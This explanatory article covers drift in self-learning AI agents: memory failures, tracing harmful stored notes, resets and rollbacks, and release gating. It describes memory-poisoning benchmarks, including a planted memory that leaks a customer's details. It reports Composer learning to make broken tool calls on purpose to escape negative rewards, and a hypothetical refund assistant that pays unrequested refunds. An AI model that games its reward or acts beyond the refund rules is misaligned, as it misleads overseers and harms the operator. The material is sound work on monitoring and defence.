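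Simple retrieval never loses a fact, yet its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points with either model because the search increasingly returned other people's details. With the complete history in its prompt, the strong model could handle the irrelevant details, and its accuracy fell by only 6 points, compared with 85 for the weak model. But it can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. The notebook improved greatly with the strong model because the model writes it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs.

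The identical figures of 0.37 are partly luck. Results varied a lot between histories (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.15), so with 18 histories the true difference between the models could be around 10 points in either direction. The two Claude models in the study lost 29 and 35 points with the same system. The broad conclusion still seems right, since even a 10-point improvement would be small compared with the notebook's.

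After session 30, the researchers also replaced the model that maintains the memory but kept the same model reading it. When GPT-6 Luna took over the notebook from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21 percentage points more of its early facts than in a paired run without the swap. The reverse swap kept 18 points fewer. But a newer model isn't always safer. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary-based memory from Haiku 4.5, it lost 64 points more than Haiku 4.5 would have. A team that upgrades its model should therefore test the old memory store with the new model over several weeks' worth of sessions, because the damage comes from later rewriting and won't appear on the first day.

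#### Why the failures are hard to see

As similar entries accumulated in simple retrieval, the agent rarely said it didn't know. Instead, it gave another person's value in a reply that looked normal. The test asked for only a name or number, which discourages an agent from expressing doubt, so deployed assistants may express it somewhat more often.

In one history, GPT-4o mini had recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand in its notebook. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The agent at first replied that it had no information about the brand, but by session 40 it was naming the brand that the user's former roommate liked. A customer would have found nothing odd in that reply, but a daily count of the notes would have shown the deletion the same day.

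Totals and counts are a particular weakness. With the full history in view, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted how many values an item had taken 92% of the time for items with six values, but only 6% of the time for items with 30. The $100 rule presents the same kind of problem because it depends on the total already paid on an order. Ordinary code should keep that total, whatever memory system the assistant uses.

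Testing memory with direct questions also overstates how well it works. Zhu and colleagues rephrased some of their questions as tasks. Instead of asking "Who is my current nutritionist?", the user asked for an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested, in many cases from the earliest sessions. A direct question contains the words to search for, but a task requires the agent to work out that it needs a name. Most of the failed emails looked complete but had a placeholder, a missing name or the wrong person's name. Only a minority of agents asked the user who the nutritionist was.

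Asking the refund assistant "What did the manager approve for order 812?" is therefore an easier test than sending it a customer's message such as "Please go ahead with the refund we agreed." The shop should test with the customer's message.

*Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a tool call from memory, supports the emphasis on searching. Failed searches were the most common type of error even in strong systems. But as the memory systems improved, a growing share of errors came from agents that retrieved the right record but didn't use it, so fixing the search alone may not be enough.

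*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes an easier check that doesn't require perfect search. Each question is answered with and without memory, and the results are sorted by whether memory improved the answer, worsened it or made no difference. The drawback is that an AI judge does the sorting. The answers that memory made worse are the first to examine for drift.

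### Finding the record responsible

AgingBench mostly traces true facts that an agent fails to recall. The day-41 note about early refund offers is a different problem, because the assistant stores, finds and uses it as the designers intended. The only way to show that this note causes the offers is to change it and see whether they stop.

*DriftGuard* does this with paired replays. It returns to the moment before the agent acts and runs the agent twice from there, with the same tools, environment and random seed. One run uses the memories as they are. For the other, a language model neutralises one memory by rewriting it to remove harmful instructions and keep harmless facts. The day-41 note might become "a customer with a late parcel received $40 and gave five stars", without the advice to offer refunds early.

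The comparison produces a score with four parts, each 0 or 1.

| Part | Equals 1 if neutralising the memory… | Day-41 note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action change | changes the tool, its arguments or the order of calls | 1: the assistant traces the parcel instead |
| Attack removal | stops an attack that had succeeded | 0: there was no attacker |
| Violation removal | prevents a breach that had occurred | 1: no unrequested offer |
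| Task recovery | turns a failed task into a success | 1, if the case counts such an offer as a failure |

The last three count only improvements, so a memory gets no blame if neutralising it makes things worse. Because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, the researchers repeat each pair three times and take the majority result for each part.

An example in the paper shows why its method doesn't simply look for suspicious text. An airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, including a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address and a harmless one that looks odd and scores highly on several automatic measures of suspicion. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the agent from leaking the customer's details.

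Asking a model whether the agent would have behaved differently without a given note may not be a reliable substitute for the replay. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested a similar shortcut on teams of agents. A model estimated how a team would do without one member, and the researchers then removed that member and reran the task. The model generally overestimated how well the reduced team would do. The paper also found that removing agents concentrated the credit on a few of them, while replacing their models spread it more evenly. How much a note seems to be to blame could likewise depend on whether the shop deletes it or rewrites it, so the shop should test the repair it plans to make.

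#### Replay against prediction

Replays are too slow to run while a customer waits, so *DriftGuard* uses them in advance to train a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Before the agent acts, this model takes the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories as input, and estimates the four parts of the score for each memory. The highest estimate is the memory's risk.

The researchers compared the predictor with leading language models given the same information and some worked examples. Claude Opus 5 did best among the language models. The table shows results for agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna on three benchmarks of planted memories, with the alarm set so that 10% of harmless memories trigger it. The shares of flags that are correct are calculated from the other published figures.

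| Benchmark | Memories that are harmful | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 | DriftGuard's flags that are right | Claude Opus 5's flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% | 19% | 15% |
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% | 46% | 40% |

The low share of correct flags on MPBench is a result of how rare harmful memories are. Of 1,000 retrieved memories, about 41 are harmful and 959 are not. The predictor finds 55% of the 41, which is about 23. It also flags 10% of the 959, which is about 96. So

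share of flags that are right = 23 ÷ (23 + 96) ≈ 19%

or about one in five. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate sounds fairly precise, but here harmless memories outnumber harmful ones by 23 to 1.

The odds would be even worse for the refund assistant. If one of its 213 notes is harmful and the same rates apply, the predictor would flag about 21 harmless notes and have a 55% chance of flagging the harmful one. Deleting every flagged note would be a poor repair. The flagged notes have some value as a shortlist for replay, because they cut the number of notes to test by about nine tenths, but the shortlist would miss the harmful note nearly half the time.

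The predictor depends heavily on context. Without the history of the current task, its score on the paper's main accuracy measure fell by about 40% on MPBench. Liang and colleagues likewise found that a note's wording was a poor guide to the harm it did.

The main reason for caution is that all three benchmarks consist of deliberate attacks. The day-41 note came from the assistant's own experience and contains no malicious instruction. Nobody has tested such a case, but the model that neutralises memories might leave the note unchanged as sensible business advice, and a predictor trained on planted memories might rate it as low risk.

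In live use, prediction is much faster than replay. *DriftGuard* retrieves four memories at a time and adds 1.52 seconds per task, about 80% of which is spent rewriting the memories it has flagged. Replaying every retrieved memory was about 20 times slower, which would be roughly half a minute per task. This comparison leaves out the time taken by the replays that produced the training data.

A shop investigating a known fault can wait half a minute. Suppose the assistant retrieved four notes in the late-parcel chat. Running the chat 20 times unchanged and 20 times with each note neutralised in turn takes 100 chats and costs $44. If the bad note raises the rate of unrequested offers from 2% to 60%, 20 runs of each version are almost always enough to identify it. Testing all 213 notes this way would take about 4,300 chats and cost about $1,880.

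If the shop doesn't know which notes the assistant retrieved, it can remove half the notes, see whether the offers stop, and repeat the test on the half that contains the cause. For 213 notes, eight rounds are enough and cost about $70 at 20 runs per round. The search works only if a single note is responsible.

Once the shop has found the note, it can use the note's date to find the chat that produced it. *MemTrace* (2026) goes further and records a memory system's operations as a graph, because an error may begin with an early write, update or deletion and cause trouble only much later. In its experiments, such failures remained difficult to diagnose even with the graph. For a simple memory store, it may be enough to record each note's date, the chat it came from and any earlier note it replaced.

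### Harm from several records together

*DriftGuard* changes one memory at a time and notes that this misses interactions between memories. Such interactions could be the norm for the refund assistant. Every highly rated offer adds a similar note, so by day 60 the store probably holds several that recommend early offers. Neutralising one would change nothing, because the others would have the same effect.

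*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing one memory at a time can miss the cause when either of two memories is enough to do the harm. Suppose an assistant makes unrequested offers in 2% of chats with neither memory and in 60% with one or both. Removing either memory alone leaves the rate at 60%, so each appears to have no effect. The Shapley value avoids this mistake by averaging the effect of adding each memory over all possible orders. The first memory added raises the rate by 58 points and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is assigned 29 points of the increase.

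Their system estimates these values by adding the retrieved memories in 16 random orders. It then hides the memory with the worst score, then the two worst, and so on, checking each time whether the agent gets the task right. The researchers tested it on 745 questions about long conversations. For each question, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 retrieved five memories, including one or two false ones that the researchers had planted.

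| Planted memories | Questions | Recovered by testing one memory at a time | Recovered by MeClear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One false memory | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two that repeat the same falsehood | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |

The simpler method did nearly as well as Yang and colleagues' method when there was only one false memory, but it almost always failed when there were two copies. On a further 85 questions, where the harm came from two memories in combination, Yang and colleagues' method recovered the right answer in 91.8% of cases. However, it identified exactly the planted memories in only 47% of all cases, and it often hid harmless ones as well. It also has to be given the right answer, so it suits known cases better than live chats.

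Sixteen orders worked in Yang and colleagues' tests, but by the error bound they prove, guaranteeing estimates within 0.05 for five memories with 95% confidence would take about 4,200. With so few memories, an investigator can test every combination instead of sampling. Five memories form only 32 combinations, and the refund assistant's four retrieved notes form 16. Running each of those 16 combinations 20 times would cost about $140.

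Yang and colleagues keep the set of retrieved memories fixed during testing to isolate the effect of each one. After a real deletion, the search may retrieve another copy of the deleted memory from further down the store. Once the shop has found the notes responsible, it should therefore delete them from a copy of the assistant and rerun the whole chat, including the search.

Some notes do harm only in combination. One note might contain the approval code a manager gave for order 812, and another might record that the payment system accepts codes more than once. Together they let the assistant pay refunds above $100 without asking anyone. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measured how often such combinations matter by splitting the text before an agent's next action into eight removable pieces, labelling the pieces the agent had no authority to rely on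 for that action, and testing every combination. Across 5,400 possible actions, unauthorised pieces accounted for 15% of the influence when the analysis considered pieces one at a time, and 35% when it considered them in threes.

The shop can tell these situations apart by testing the current assistant with each suspect note removed, and the approved version with each note added on its own.

| Situation | Remove one note from the current assistant | Add one note to the approved version |
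| --- | --- | --- |
| One harmful note | Violations fall | Violations rise |
| Two notes, either of which is enough | No change | Violations rise |
| Two notes that do harm only together | Violations fall | No change |

For four suspect notes, this takes eight altered versions and two unaltered ones. At 20 runs each, that is 200 chats, which cost $88. The method can fail when larger groups of notes cause the harm. For example, if it takes any two of three notes to cause harm, removing or adding one has no effect, and the shop would have to try pairs. Testing all 22,578 pairs of the 213 notes would cost about $199,000, so the shop should try only pairs that the assistant retrieved together in chats that went wrong.

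## What does resetting an agent fix, and what does it lose?

Deleting one bad note is the easiest way to repair the refund assistant, but the shop has to find the note first. If the search fails or several components have drifted together, the shop can reset all or part of the assistant, or roll it back to day 40, the night before it wrote the note about early refund offers.

| What the shop resets | What it removes | What remains |
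| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Unfinished chats and summaries of them | Notes, tools and weights, so the next chat can retrieve the same bad note |
| Memory store | All 213 notes and their search index | Retrained weights, saved tools, and notes already copied into open chats |
| Tools and permissions | Tools the assistant wrote, stored approval codes | Notes that recommend the deleted tools |
| Weights | Everything the model learned through retraining | The whole harness, including the memory store |
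| Everything | All changes since approval | Whatever the assistant has sent or written elsewhere |

When a chatbot misbehaves, most people start a new chat, which resets only the context. This works if the model has no memory, but it leaves the day-41 note in place.

Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent's memory is easier to roll back than its weights because people can read and correct it. If the operator trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model), it can undo that training by removing the adapter. If the adapter has been merged into the model, the operator needs a copy saved before the merge.

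A rollback keeps more useful learning than a full reset, but only if the shop knows when the drift began. If a note from day 35 also encourages early refunds, restoring the day-40 version restores that note too. The shop should test the restored version on the known cases before it goes live. It should also keep a copy of the drifted version, which it needs to trace the cause of the fault.

### What survives a reset

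Suppose the assistant has added the comment "goodwill refund offered" to 30 orders in the shop's order system. After a full reset, it looks up one of those orders, reads the comment and pays the refund. The warehouse may also run its own agent, which has noted from the assistant's messages that late parcels qualify for a $40 refund.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats a rollback as limited in scope until the summaries, caches and other agents that inherited bad material have passed their own tests. A rollback can cover only the copies someone has found. The survey recommends recording which places investigators checked and which they couldn't reach.

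Another survey, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), describes After-DeleteBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent reconstructs deleted information, writes it back into memory, or recalls it in a later session. Because an agent might also guess the information, the benchmark compares agents that saw it before deletion with agents that never saw it.

Restoring a saved state can cause new damage too. If the shop restores a version from ten minutes before a $120 refund, the assistant has no record of having paid. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently after a restore, so the payment system may treat the second attempt as a new refund. A restore can also bring back an approval code that the assistant has already used. The remedy is to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the agent and return the recorded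 result when the agent tries to repeat one. Only 27 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey offer any way to roll back.

The most basic limit of a reset is that it doesn't change how the agent learns. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the shop has restored the agent, θ, but left the learning rule, f, unchanged. Customers still give five stars for unexpected money, and the harness still prompts the model to write down a lesson from every highly rated chat. The assistant took 41 days to write the bad note the first time and may take about as long again. If a background process extracts memories from old chat logs, the note could be back the next morning. To prevent this, the shop would also have to change the learning rule, for instance by ignoring ratings from chats in which the assistant offered money.

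### Resets in image classifiers

The clearest experiments on resets concern image classifiers that adapt in use. A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on foggy, blurred or noisy ones, so researchers let it adjust some of its weights as new, unlabeled images arrive. The classifier typically trains itself to be more confident in its answers, which helps while most of them are right. When many are wrong, it becomes more confident in its mistakes, until it puts nearly every image into a few classes, a failure researchers call collapse.

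In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tried a simple remedy: restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps, where each step was a batch of 64 images. They compared this with the same kind of adaptation without resets and with a classifier that never adapted.

| | Shorter test | Ten times longer test, medium difficulty | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
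| Adaptation without resets | 43.8% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| Adaptation with resets | 46.5% | 38.9% | 37.9% |

Adaptation without resets did nearly as well as adaptation with them on the shorter test, but it collapsed almost completely on the longer one. All but one of the earlier methods that Press and colleagues tested, including some designed to prevent collapse, ended up worse than not adapting. The exception averaged 35.5%, but it too fell below the non-adapting version when they switched to a different type of classifier.

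#### Resetting when collapse threatens

A fixed schedule often resets at the wrong moment. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found that about 40% of the periodic resets on the hardest level of the longer test reduced accuracy. These harmful resets lowered it by 11.6 percentage points on average, while the helpful ones raised it by only 4.3. The classifier needed an average of 214 batches to recover from a harmful reset, and resets came every 1,000 batches.

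Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, first estimates how close the classifier is to collapse. It averages the classifier's raw scores for each class over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p_c, and calculates:

C_t = Σ p_c × ln p_c

With 1,000 classes, C_t is about −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability, so a higher value means less varied answers. The method resets when C_t is higher than C̄, a running average of its earlier values. Because C̄ comes from the classifier's own recent history, a stream that naturally contains mostly dogs does not keep triggering resets.

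The second step decides how much of the network to reset:

r_t = r₀ + λ × (C_t − C̄_{t−1})

Here r_t is the share of layers to reset, r₀ is a minimum share, and λ controls how quickly the share grows with the severity of the problem. The method resets layers starting from the output end because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. In a network with 15 layers, r_t = 0.5 means resetting the last eight.

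The third step recovers some of the lost knowledge. The method keeps long-run averages of the weights, θ̄, and an estimate F of how much each weight mattered for earlier images. After a reset, it adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ_F × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

This pulls important weights back towards their old averages and leaves unimportant ones free to change. The pull strengthens when the current classifier disagrees with the original on more images, which suggests that conditions have moved further from the original training data.

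Lim and colleagues report a 44% relative improvement over the previous best result on the hardest level, from 15.41% to 22.21% accuracy, or 6.8 percentage points. Compared with periodic resets, the gain was 1.7 points on the easy level and 2.8 on the medium one. With a different type of network, the gain on the hardest level was 2.4 points, or 9%, so the 44% is close to a best case.

Tests that removed parts of the method showed that most of its benefit came from choosing when and where to reset. The full method averaged 38.3% accuracy across the three levels. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when a fixed schedule replaced the collapse signal and to 35.4% when every layer was reset each time, but only to 37.8% without the recovery step. About 38% of the new method's resets still lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and the classifier recovered in 32 batches.

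Resetting late can be worse than not resetting at all. In one set-up, raising the threshold so that resets came later cut average accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%, compared with 35.9% without any resets. The delay let corrupted weights into the averages that the recovery step uses. A shop that overwrites its backup of the assistant every night runs a similar risk, because after a few weeks of unnoticed drift its only backup has drifted too.

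#### What may not apply to language agents

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so collapse shows up as a loss of variety. But the refund assistant can word its offers of money in many ways while making the same mistake. The shop could instead monitor the share of chats that contain an offer, but if the approved assistant already made a few improper offers, a storm that delayed deliveries would also raise that share.

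A classifier also loses little by forgetting, because it relearns the current kind of blur from the next few thousand images. An assistant that has forgotten where the order number appears on outlet receipts must wait for a customer to show it such a receipt. Lim and colleagues found that even unnecessary resets tended to improve accuracy, because they interrupted biased updates. Unnecessary resets seem unlikely to help an agent whose notes are mostly useful.

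The classifiers' original weights remained a sensible starting point throughout the tests, but an assistant restored to its approved state may give customers an outdated returns address. Notes also have no layers, so the rule for choosing what to reset doesn't help decide which notes to delete. Short tests are probably a danger for agents too, because an agent that learns from its own mistakes can appear to work well for a long time.

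### Wiping, pruning and repairing an agent's memory

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent for agent memory in *TEPA*. In each of 160 tasks, a simulated agent chose a tool and learned whether it had worked. Partway through, the right tool changed without notice, and the researchers measured the agent's success while its old memories were wrong. They repeated this with 50 random seeds.

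| What happens to memory | Success after the change |
| --- | --- |
| Append-only: the agent keeps every record in use | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| The agent wipes everything after detecting failure | 0.796 |
| The researchers wipe everything exactly when conditions change | 0.812 |
| The agent retires only the contradicted records | 0.950 |

Append-only memory performed worse than no memory because the agent kept retrieving outdated advice. Letting new records overwrite old ones also scored 0.210. The agent in this set-up recorded only successes, and it had none while it kept choosing the old tool, so no new records replaced the old ones.

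Wiping everything after a failure did almost as well as wiping at exactly the right time, which is encouraging for resets triggered by a signal, but selective repair beat both. The results were similar when the tools processed real files. Append-only memory scored 0.203, no memory scored 0.298 and selective repair scored 0.950.

The selective method gives each record a key, such as "returns address", and a value. It counts how often later experience supports the record (s) or contradicts it (f), and estimates the record's reliability as:

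q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

The method retires a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to fall that far, so a second rule retires any record that has at least three recent outcomes if fewer than 34% of them were successes. Retired records stay in an archive, where the agent doesn't retrieve them but people can inspect them.

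This method works when later evidence contradicts the bad memory. For the refund assistant, it might do the opposite of what the shop wants, because every unrequested offer that earns five stars counts as support for the day-41 note and raises q. The method could count breaches of the refund rules as contradictions, but the shop would first need a way to detect them.

The tool experiments also used simple programs in place of a language model, so the scores show how the memory rules behave rather than how well a real agent would do. Zhou and colleagues did test a language model on questions about changing facts. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with selective repair, but simple overwriting did as well as selective repair. On questions that required it to link several facts, selective repair scored only 4%.

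Append-only memory is a realistic design. *StaleBench* (2026) found that version 2.0.11 of Mem0 normally saves memories only by adding records. After a fact changed, it kept both the old and new facts and ranked the old one first, whereas version 0.1.118 had replaced the old one. In a larger test, 329 statements produced 857 records and no updates, compared with 238 records when updating and deletion were available.

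#### Removing planted memories

In other experiments, researchers plant a harmful memory and then try to remove it. Removal usually works if the investigator knows which record to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted record and running the search again restored the clean answer in more than 90% of the cases where the record had changed it.

A repair also has to leave the harmless memories intact. *MemSecBench* (2026) checks a repair by comparing the memory store before and after, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it deleted. The harmful memory must be gone or corrected, and the content of every harmless one must still be there.

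*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) shows that losing harmless memories can make an agent less accurate. Its method weakens suspicious memories, then gradually restores those that turn out to be harmless. For an agent that answers questions about health records, accuracy was 85.0% with the best restoration setting and 67.4% without restoration. Attacks were equally unsuccessful in both cases, so a security test alone would not have revealed the difference.

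PurgeBench, which *memorywire* (2026) introduces, combines these concerns in one score:

recovery = harmonic mean of (share of bad material removed, usefulness kept) × resistance to re-emergence

The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is zero if either is zero. Doing nothing removes no bad material and wiping the store keeps no useful material, so both score zero. A repair that removes 90% of the bad material and keeps 60% of the useful material scores 0.72 if none of the bad material returns, or 0.36 if resistance to re-emergence is 0.5.

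The benchmark plants 30 harmful entries, some of them dormant or disguised. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the scanner checked for hidden instructions and leaked secrets, not plausible falsehoods. The most effective aid was provenance, a record of where each entry came from. The benchmark and the memory format that stores this provenance share the same designers, so an independent test would help, but the result makes sense. If each of the refund assistant's notes recorded its source, the shop could delete everything the assistant had inferred from star ratings and keep everything a manager had told it.

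Editing a record can erase earlier facts that retiring it would preserve. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of questions about earlier facts, while systems that preserved the old versions answered nearly all of them. If a customer posted a lamp to the old returns address in May, the assistant helping them still needs that address on file.

Regular maintenance can reduce the need for resets. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", a process that reorganises an agent's memory and corrects its mistakes. In Lorica's example, a wrong note about a location kept misleading an agent until an offline review caught it. This kind of review suits factual errors, but the day-41 note may be accurate.

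### Measuring what a reset would cost

To find out what a wipe would lose, the shop can run a control copy of the current assistant and have the harness erase the copy's memory after every task. Both get the same tasks, and the difference in their results measures the value of what the assistant has learned. Lorica recommends comparing accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two copies' scores the gain. To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

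normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If the refund assistant resolves 90% of chats with its memory and 80% without, it gains 10 of a possible 20 points, a normalised gain of 50%. The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, achieved 25.4%. One dedicated memory system achieved 8.6% and was the most expensive to run.

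How much a wipe lowers performance depends heavily on the work. If 10% of the shop's chats refer back to an earlier one and memory raises success on those from zero to 70%, a wipe would initially lower overall success by 7 percentage points. But for preferences that had changed, Zhou and colleagues' best method did no better overall than an agent without memory, so a wipe would not have measurably lowered performance.

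Counting an agent's notes is a poor substitute for comparing it with the control copy. In one experiment that Lorica describes, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further. Agents also ignore some of what they retrieve. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent was shown the right value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30.

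*Hippo* (2026) found that an agent's performance first improved as it accumulated experience, then declined, and finally fell below that of an agent without memory. At that point, wiping the memory would immediately improve performance.

An overall gain can hide a mixture of good and bad effects, so the shop should calculate it separately for each category of case. Suppose memory saves $4 of staff time a day on ordinary chats and loses $2 a day through unrequested refunds. The net gain is $2, but a reset would sacrifice the full $4 of useful learning, at least for a while. If the assistant relearns it at a steady pace over ten days, the loss is:

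R = $4 × 10 ÷ 2 = $20

The division by two reflects the gradual recovery. Any staff time spent on the reset itself would come on top.

### How often to reset

If drift grows gradually, the shop can balance the cost of resetting against the cost of waiting. Let each reset cost R, and let the daily loss from drift grow by k every day. After t days the assistant is losing kt a day, so the total loss over T days is about kT² ÷ 2. Dividing by T and adding the cost of one reset gives:

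average daily cost = R ÷ T + kT ÷ 2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The slope of this curve is −R ÷ T² + k ÷ 2, and setting it to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2R ÷ k)

With R = $20 and k = $0.10, T = √400 = 20 days. Resets and drift then cost $1 a day each. An interval of 10 or 40 days would raise the total from $2 to $2.50 a day, so a rough estimate is good enough. The interval depends only on the ratio of R to k, so a larger shop with R = $2,000 and k = $10 should also reset every 20 days.

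The formula assumes that each reset removes all the drift and that drift then grows at the same pace as before. It also leaves out the further useful learning that a longer interval would allow. If that learning is worth more each day than the daily growth in losses, scheduled resets aren't worthwhile.

#### Software rejuvenation

Engineers have long restarted ordinary programs for similar reasons. Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described the practice in 1995 as software rejuvenation. A program that runs for weeks may accumulate rounding errors or fail to release memory, and a planned restart at a quiet hour clears these problems before they cause a crash.

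In the standard theory, a planned restart is worthwhile if it is less disruptive than a crash and if the risk of a crash rises with running time. If the risk stays constant, restarting a healthy program doesn't make a crash any less likely. Resetting an agent is similar, but it discards things the agent was supposed to learn as well as clutter. Neither a restart nor a reset fixes the underlying cause, so the program still has the bug that leaks memory and the assistant still learns from star ratings.

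#### Why sudden collapse favours a signal

The simulated agent that collapsed at round 60 had behaved well until it learned that refunds earn high ratings. A scheduled reset at round 50 would have erased harmless memories, and the agent could still have learned the same lesson a few rounds later.

Suppose a bad note is equally likely to appear on any day, appears on average once every 100 days, and then costs $10 a day until the shop resets the assistant. The expected daily loss grows by about 0.01 × $10 = $0.10 a day, which is the same k as before. Scheduled resets every 20 days would again cost about $2 a day. But most of them would wipe an assistant that had nothing wrong with it, since a bad note appears in only about one 20-day period in five.

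The alternative is to test often and reset only after an alarm. Running five late-parcel chats every three days costs about $0.73 a day. For a jump in unrequested offers from 2% to 60%, this small test has 91% power and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, so the average delay is about 1.8 days. The daily costs are:

| | Cost per day |
| --- | --- |
| Tests: 5 × $0.44 ÷ 3 | $0.73 |
| Resets and losses before detection: 0.01 × ($20 + $10 × 1.8) | $0.38 |
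| Unnecessary resets: 0.004 ÷ 3 × $20 | $0.03 |
| **Total** | **$1.14** |

That is a little over half the cost of the schedule. The advantage is much greater for the larger shop, where R is $2,000 and a bad note costs $1,000 a day. The tests cost the same as before, and the total is about $41 a day, compared with about $200 for scheduled resets.

Resetting in response to a signal works only if the signal is cheap and reliable. For a gradual rise in violations from 1% to 3%, one adequate test costs $673, more than 33 resets at $20 each, so the smaller shop would do better with a schedule. An agent can also drift in both ways, in which case the shop could run the small test every few days, reset the assistant when it fails, and keep a long scheduled interval for drift that the test is too weak to detect.

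## How can drift be told from learning that was wanted?

Resetting the refund assistant after every change would erase the useful things it has learned, so someone has to decide which changes count as drift. A developer that retrains its model from live use has to make that decision at every release. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has described releasing retrained models several times a day.

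### A model retrained every five hours

Cursor's model, Composer, edits code, reads files and runs commands for programmers. Cursor trains it mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Most of this happens in simulated coding environments. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They therefore trained Composer on real use as well, in a cycle of about five hours:

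1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites.
5. If the tests show no significant loss, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The suites include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. Jackson and colleagues also compared versions in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. They report these changes for Composer 1.5:

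| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

None of these measures shows whether the model followed a specification. The first could even improve for a bad reason, because users will keep a larger share of a model's edits if it avoids risky ones.

Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They say editing rates would otherwise have fallen steeply.

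Composer also learned to make broken tool calls on purpose. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so a broken call on a hard task let the model avoid a negative reward. If the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the model succeeds with probability s, a real attempt has an average reward of 2s − 1. A discarded example in effect has a reward of 0, so breaking the call is better for the model whenever s is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The refund assistant could learn something similar if the shop retrained it on customer ratings but left out the chats it had passed to a manager, because it could then avoid bad ratings by passing every difficult customer to a manager.

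Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users who are trying to get work done will object, whereas cheating in a simulation only produces a higher score. The argument is fair for code, since programmers have to live with the result. It is much weaker for the refund assistant, because a customer who gets $40 without asking has no reason to object. User feedback can separate wanted learning from drift only where users want what the specification requires.

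It is unclear whether Cursor still runs this cycle. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor credited the May 2026 release to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. By November, the models menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer. Neither fact shows that live retraining has stopped.

### Why the previous version is not enough

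Jackson and colleagues describe the release tests as a check that the new version isn't worse than the previous one. They don't mention comparing it with the original version, and without that comparison a developer can miss a gradual decline.

Suppose a company tolerates a loss of up to 1 percentage point at each release, and every release loses 0.4 points. A new version every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. If the approved version passed 95% of the tests, the results would be:

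| Release | Pass rate | Change from the previous version | Change from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 94.2% | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 93.8% | −0.4 | −1.2 (alarm) |
| 34 | 81.4% | −0.4 | −13.6 (alarm) |

Every release passes when it is compared with its predecessor, even though the model loses 13.6 points in a week. Comparison with the original triggers an alarm at the third release.

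This assumes exact measurement. With 1,000 test cases, the typical chance error at these pass rates is about 0.7 points, so the real alarm might come a few releases earlier or later. But the gap from the original keeps growing until it is much larger than the chance error, while the gap from the previous version stays at 0.4 points. A stricter limit on each release wouldn't help much, because the company would have to detect losses of 0.03 points to keep the week's total loss below 1 point.

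The comparison with the previous version is still worth making. If useful learning has raised the pass rate from 95% to 98% and one release then drops it to 95.5%, the new version is better than the original but has lost most of what the company gained. The comparison also shows which release did the damage. A sensible gate therefore requires both:

- new score ≥ original score − 1; and
- new score ≥ previous score − 1.

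As under ESCROW's rule, the company should apply both conditions to each category of case.

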